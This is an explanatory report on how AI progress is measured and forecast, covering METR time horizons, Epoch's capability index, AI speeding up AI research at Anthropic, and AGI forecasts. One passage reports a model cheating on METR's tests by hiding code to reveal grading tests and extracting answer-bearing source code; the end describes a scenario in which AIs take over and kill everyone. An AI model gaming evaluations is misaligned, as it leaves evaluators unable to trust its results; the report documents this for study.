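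METR has since changed what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also calls those capabilities harder to measure.

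### Three doubling times from one table

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, one can calculate when it will reach a given length. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Five doublings would bring that to about 171 hours, slightly more than a working month of 167 hours. METR's January table supports three different doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
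|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | autumn 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | early 2027 |

The 196-day fit also uses results from the older set of tasks for models released before 2023, because METR never retested those models. Starting from 256 minutes instead of 320 would delay each date by one to two months, while the choice of fit moves the date by about 17 months.

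The result for Mythos Preview can't show which rate is right, because its range of 8.5 to 55 hours includes the horizons that all three rates give for early April 2026 (about 9, 11 and 15 hours). The best single estimate, at least 16 hours, only weakly favors the fastest rate.

One of several reasons not to rely on the 89-day estimate is that the choice of tasks affects the result. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, although the model was the same.

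A doubling may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but needs a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easy stretch during 2024, which probably makes the 89-day doubling time look shorter than it otherwise would. After that stretch, the doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 took about 113 days on average.

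The growth may also have had a temporary cause. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. A company can increase this kind of training tenfold at little cost while it is a small part of the budget, but after that it can't grow much faster than the budget itself.

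A reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time is about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon, and Anthropic also gives roughly four. These figures are close to the 131-day row of the table. If the trend continues at that rate, in autumn 2027 AI will be able to complete checkable software tasks that take a person a working month, with a 50 percent success rate.

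### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index draws on many benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests of AI, and doesn't require anyone to time people. Epoch assumes that each model has one overall level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A model's expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch's program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best fit all the known scores.

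This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, and a newer one scores 95 percent on it and 20 percent on a hard benchmark. A third, newer still, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 60 percent. Epoch can use the middle model's two scores to estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, and therefore how far apart the oldest and newest models are. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

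On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. These scores come from Epoch's published tables, which differ slightly between editions. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1 and by nearly 25 in the 21 months after it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth was about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it found growth of 14 points a year.

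Epoch's figures show one acceleration in 2024 and fairly steady growth since. This partly supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was close to trend on Epoch's index when its result on METR's chart was causing alarm. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but some of that speedup came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders.

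The index and METR's chart agree fairly well on speed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

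### How quickly tests reach their ceiling

A benchmark can only track progress while models get some of its problems right and others wrong. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent 14 months later, in September 2026, and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

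The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer key lowers the highest score a model can get, so some of the rise may reflect the corrections. The corrections can't explain most of it, because a model that scores 5 percent has answered very few problems correctly.

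ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can play simple games without instructions, working out the rules and the goal as it goes. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3* in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

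A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The lower score, 62.7 percent, came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher score, 99.9 percent, came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The higher score is more useful for someone who wants to know what the model can do with the best available help. The 37.2-point gap between them is larger than Opus 5's score two months earlier.

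Saturation also makes it hard to write a benchmark into law. If New York's legislators had used a FrontierMath Tier 4 score as a capability trigger in the RAISE Act, models would have reached the test's ceiling before the law applied to anyone.

### Success half the time

Marcus's main objection to METR's chart is that a system that fails half the time is not reliable. METR replies that its 80 percent horizons are shorter but grow at about the same rate. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio stays the same, models will reach any given task length at 80 percent success two doublings after they reach it at 50 percent, or about eight months later at the recent pace.

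The wait for 99 percent success would be longer. By the formula above, with b equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 99 percent chance of success only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Going from 10 minutes to 16 hours would take between six and seven doublings, or more than two years. METR hasn't measured 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could spoil the result. It expects these horizons to follow a similar trend, but that is an extrapolation. Marcus is therefore right that the headline figures overstate what people can safely hand over to a model, although on METR's own tasks, requiring higher reliability shortens the horizons much more than it slows their growth.

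Cheating makes the level of AI capabilities even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, cheated more often than any other public model it had run with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

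METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on the method. The extremes are more than four doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the values reliable.

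### Few long tasks, and few people timed

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Nathan Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

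A reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), suggests that these problems affect the horizons themselves more than the doubling time. It accounted for people's failed attempts and the uncertainty in their times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

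If METR's people were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would finish them faster than others could. The chart would then understate the longest horizons, and progress would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

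### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite right answer, they require no negotiation with colleagues, and mistakes along the way seldom do much harm. METR acknowledges this, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels and with weaker data.

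The people whom METR times are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the project can be much faster, up to about ten times according to Naam, so a "16-hour" task might take them only a couple of hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Those are large gains in seven months, but performance was far below what METR measured. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, while in October OpenAI's agents failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research.

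Naam argues that the gap is growing. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, and a tenfold difference in familiarity with the work would not fully explain the difference.

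Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two ranges suggests roughly why Naam sees slow progress where OpenAI sees fast progress. The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The length for 80 percent success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents could do many more long tasks but were hardly more dependable on short ones. Two ranges are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and the 80 percent figures are extrapolated far outside them. If the pattern is real, METR's reply to Marcus doesn't carry over from its test tasks to a company's daily work.

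METR has also compared agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest in which volunteers cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 percent gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two improved the speed by 1 and 1.5 percent, and the others gained little or nothing. The models started from a program that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so easy gains were scarce. Companies have also released stronger models since. Still, a model that can complete long, well-defined programming tasks may add little to a project where the hard part is finding a new idea.

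METR's November update found the same weakness on tasks that need judgment. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks need such answers too. The work that companies can most easily train models to do is therefore also the easiest to measure, and progress on it may be weak evidence of progress on other work.

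Good evidence shows that AI has improved faster since 2024, and that the length of well-defined computer tasks a model can handle has recently doubled about every four months. Evidence on how long a task the best models can now complete is poor, because METR's original set has almost no tasks longer than two working days and results can depend heavily on the harness or on how evaluators count cheating. An official can reasonably plan for several more doublings over the life of a bill. None of these measures can yet show whether a model could do a researcher's job for a month.

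## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An official who plans for several more doublings is assuming that the recent rate of progress will hold, but it could rise. Much of the work of building an AI system is writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results, and AI now helps with all three. If each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next, forecasts based on past rates will underestimate progress, and people will have less time between the first clear warning and the harm. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. A law that takes four years to make would then do little good unless legislators had begun it well before they saw a need for it.

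### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Progress then comes only from better algorithms and training methods, which raise software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of the same chips. When software efficiency doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research.

Each doubling of software efficiency may also take more research than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r = 2, doubling the total doubles efficiency twice. If r = 0.5, the total has to quadruple for efficiency to double once.

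In general, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Total |
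|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

The acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1; below that, progress slows again even though AI is doing all the work. At r = 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that any number of them would fit into less than 21 months. That is physically impossible, so some limit outside the formula would have to slow progress first.

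Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The value of r is hard to work out from history, because laboratories have added staff, money and chips at the same time, and it isn't clear how much each contributed. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

### What could hold the feedback back

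The most debated limit is computing power. AI researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments, so twice as many of them sharing the same chips won't do twice as much useful research. Suppose they do only √2, or about 1.41, times as much. The factor in the formula then becomes 2^(1/r − 0.5). With r = 2, every doubling takes six months, and with r = 1, each takes 1.41 times as long as the last. This change alone removes the runaway growth from the table's top row. Laboratories keep buying chips, which helps, but new chip factories take years to build.

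Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a laboratory needs a three-month training run to learn whether a method works at full scale, adding a million AI researchers won't shorten the run, although they might think of a smaller test that predicts the result. Data can run short too. A program can generate and grade endless mathematics problems, but if the task is to run a business or design a drug, developers have to wait for real-world results to learn whether the model's answer was right.

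The tasks that people still have to do limit how much AI can speed up research. If these tasks make up a tenth of the work and go no faster than before, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Cutting the human share to a hundredth would raise that limit to a hundred times, so automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating the first half.

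### The laboratories' own figures

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. It also reported that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another reported test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, which reported these figures, noted that they were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares.

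In September, Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Numbers like these are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to calculate what the figure implies for a researcher's whole output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that output more than doubled in every standard economic model he considered. A simple case shows why this is plausible. In one common kind of model, if coding accounts for a third of what determines a researcher's output and nothing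 else changes, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding accounts for half, output rises 2.8-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling, and agents may well write longer code than people for the same job.

A controlled trial should be more reliable than any of this, but METR has had trouble running one. Its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took 20 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR began another that August, with more programmers and newer tools. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The people who gained most from AI were probably among them, so the results would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an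 hour to $50, and it couldn't time people reliably when they had several agents working at once. The 20 percent slowdown was measured with tools that are now old, and METR has no equally good measurement for newer ones.

Even a perfect trial on programmers wouldn't show how fast a whole company is advancing. Anthropic's August risk report put the company's speedup below twofold, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was even less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR later read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic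 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

By September, Anthropic had still not reported a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

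### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR got a much closer look. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the company's own forecasts, and interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work. METR published its conclusions on November 5.

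METR's main measurement is that Anthropic has improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Part of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reported. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

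The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It limited this judgment to well-specified tasks and added that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its researchers disagreed about the figure, though most of those on the project settled on about two.

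METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, attributing 80 percent of the extra speed to AI means that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. A group of forecasters, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), also drew 1.7 from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* before moving their forecasts earlier. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3 times, the part due to AI is about 1.2 times.

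These numbers surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November at less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15- to 1.3-fold during the year. METR had its own reasons to doubt a marked acceleration. Research tends to yield less as it goes on, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. The data moved METR's researchers away from what they had expected, which counts in METR's favor. But those reasons for doubt are still good, and a reader who can't see the data has less cause to drop them.

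METR acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report of about 100 pages, by subpoena if necessary. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible, given that OpenAI has published monthly success rates for its agents on real research tasks and Google has begun to do something similar.

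### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and that the average answer for Mythos Preview was a fourfold increase. By October, users of the best internal model estimated an increase of around twelvefold in informal polls on the company's chat system, about double what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and an increase in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal increase for the company.

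A twelvefold gain for each employee is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, of which the researcher spends six working and six waiting for training runs. If AI makes the work twelve times as fast, the work takes half a week, but the waiting still takes six. The project now takes 6.5 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The researcher can start other projects during the wait, but those also need chips.

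The same example shows why Lifland and colleagues consider speeding up the whole company 1.7-fold much more significant than making its employees 1.7 times as productive. To finish the project 1.7 times as fast, the researcher would have to work nearly six times as fast as before, doing six weeks of work in slightly more than one.

The twelvefold figure is also probably too high. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. People may also count work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as a fifth version of a chart, as if it were worth as much as the rest. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the earlier fourfold claim, taken literally, is very unlikely. Anthropic would have to gain as much from its AI as it would if its technical staff had no AI but could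 do four hours of everything, including thinking and meetings, in each hour.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

A method that Anthropic adopted late could have produced much the same curve. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which companies train partly through large-scale reinforcement learning, made a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the whole field's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

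Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, about a year apart. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because the agents available in 2024 weren't good enough. It would be a bit of a coincidence if such a similar doubling at Anthropic had a completely different cause.

METR accepts part of this. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. If METR is right and the rate of improvement has been fairly steady over the past year, the gains from other causes must have shrunk about as fast as the gains from AI grew. This is possible, since reinforcement learning is cheap to expand only while it is a small part of a company's budget. Alternatively, the rate may have risen a second time during 2026, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further. If Anthropic published those rates month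 by month, outsiders could probably tell which explanation is right. Without them, nostalgebraist's objection remains a serious reason to doubt the 80 percent figure, though it doesn't show that AI contributed little.

Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration. That doesn't refute Imas and Garicano, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and training material. It does seem to weaken a narrower explanation. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have improved so much because it was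 an unusually large model, in which case Anthropic's progress would fall back toward its old rate.

The factor of 1.9 also depends on the baseline, since a slower baseline makes the ratio larger. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was a third higher than it looked, the ratio falls to about 1.4, which is also what METR got when it included every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower result may mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

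METR also warns that the index consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, so scores may be rising faster than AI's usefulness in research. But it notes that practical impact has sometimes grown faster than the index.

Naam's evidence from real research tasks shows that agents at OpenAI and Google are 80 percent reliable only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes. These figures do not necessarily contradict the doubling of research speed in METR's report, because Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work as an assistant and contributes little entirely on its own. A researcher can hand over dozens of quarter-hour tasks a day, notice the one in five that fails and try it again. An agent running a month-long project alone would have nobody to catch its mistakes, and they would add up. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI is about to do research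 without people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it already helps them go faster. The figures also cover only OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not released comparable data.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Progress that doubles in speed and stays there is very different from progress that keeps getting faster. METR's report is mainly evidence that the speed has already changed. In the feedback model, what happens next depends on r and on the limits, and METR didn't measure either directly.

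In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. He is less sure that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. He divides that feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better models.

Davidson now thinks the link from better models to labor is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in useful research labor. Chips could become a bottleneck in the link from labor to research. Some economists hold that if one input to research speeds up and another doesn't, the slower one sets the pace. Davidson thinks this strong version of the bottleneck argument is wrong, because progress at Anthropic had apparently sped up while growth in computing power had not. A bottleneck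 could still appear later, when there is much more AI labor for each chip, which he always found more plausible. He also raises the possibility that many of the best algorithms work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not keep discovering them without more computing power.

His argument about the chips holds only if AI caused most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, there has been a much weaker test of what more labor can do with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson recognizes that someone who doubts that AI sped up the research should conclude instead that research is yielding more progress than expected, which strengthens the link from research to better models. That conclusion would also raise the estimate of r, though by less if the extra progress came from a single training method that will soon stop yielding gains.

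METR found no evidence of significant obstacles in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. In his response to the report, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could by default speed up further.

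Davidson thinks the feedback "could go either way", but he expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI automates all of AI research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. An official who had counted on six years to prepare would then have two or three.

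## What forecasts say about when, and how well they have done

The official in that example took the six years from a forecast, but published forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026 one group expected AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in about a year. A survey published two months earlier gave machines an even chance of being able to do every job by 2098. Some of this gap is because forecasters answer different questions, but much of it is real disagreement.

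### The main forecasts

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analyzed 1,580 responses. It thinks employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. The responses also predate every model in METR's table except GPT-4.

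The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The institute asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. The median expert answers were 80 percent and 2050. If 2050 is read as an even-odds date, someone who holds both views sees only a 40 percent chance of agreement by then (0.8 × 0.5).

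Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its easier AI milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, builds a mathematical model of AI progress and adjusts the results by judgment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their August forecasts for an "automated coder". The group turned to harder milestones in November.

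| Forecast | Event | Method and date | 50% date and spread | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Survey of 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065); superforecasters 2047 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
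| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Model and judgment, August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027 (80% range January 2027 to April 2030); Lifland January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
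| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Extrapolations and judgment, November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | Same | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |

### Different events and different beliefs

AI Impacts' forecast dates for tasks and for occupations are still 56 years apart, down from 69, so the forecasts continue to depend heavily on how the question is worded.

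Researchers also disagree about what AGI means. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 of them when it would arrive, defining it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent said it already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but these respondents can hardly have been thinking of the system that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect around 2050.

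People also confuse what AI could do with what it is used for. The blogger Scott Alexander separates the two in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and only a 50 percent chance that it would be doing half of them within the following ten years. His view could therefore be described as a forecast of either 2034 or the 2040s, depending on which of the two is meant.

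The expert panel expects AGI about two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects the most advanced of its milestones in the table, even though the panel's milestone demands less ability. The panel's AGI has to beat nine professionals in ten, while the AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI at least as good as the top experts in virtually all cognitive work. The panel also requires that the system be on sale at a limited price and that most of the panel recognize it as AGI. Its experts could also factor in regulation or war, which the AI Futures Project sets aside. These differences might explain several years of the gap, but probably not all of it.

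The difference in beliefs is clearer in the answers to one of the institute's questions, because everyone was forecasting the same line on METR's chart. The question was when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the general public 2037. When the survey opened in April, the best model managed 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight (log₂(8/1.5)). Even at METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, those doublings would take 16 months, until August 2027, so the experts must have expected the trend to slow down a lot.

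Experts also disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A panel's median is therefore not a consensus, and another equally qualified group might well produce a different median.

The institute itself once misdescribed one of its forecasts. It had asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call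 it rapid, could give much the same answer as one who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance.

### AI 2027 and its first revisions

The AI Futures Project became famous in April 2025 for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI agents take over programming and then AI research by 2027, and each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers.

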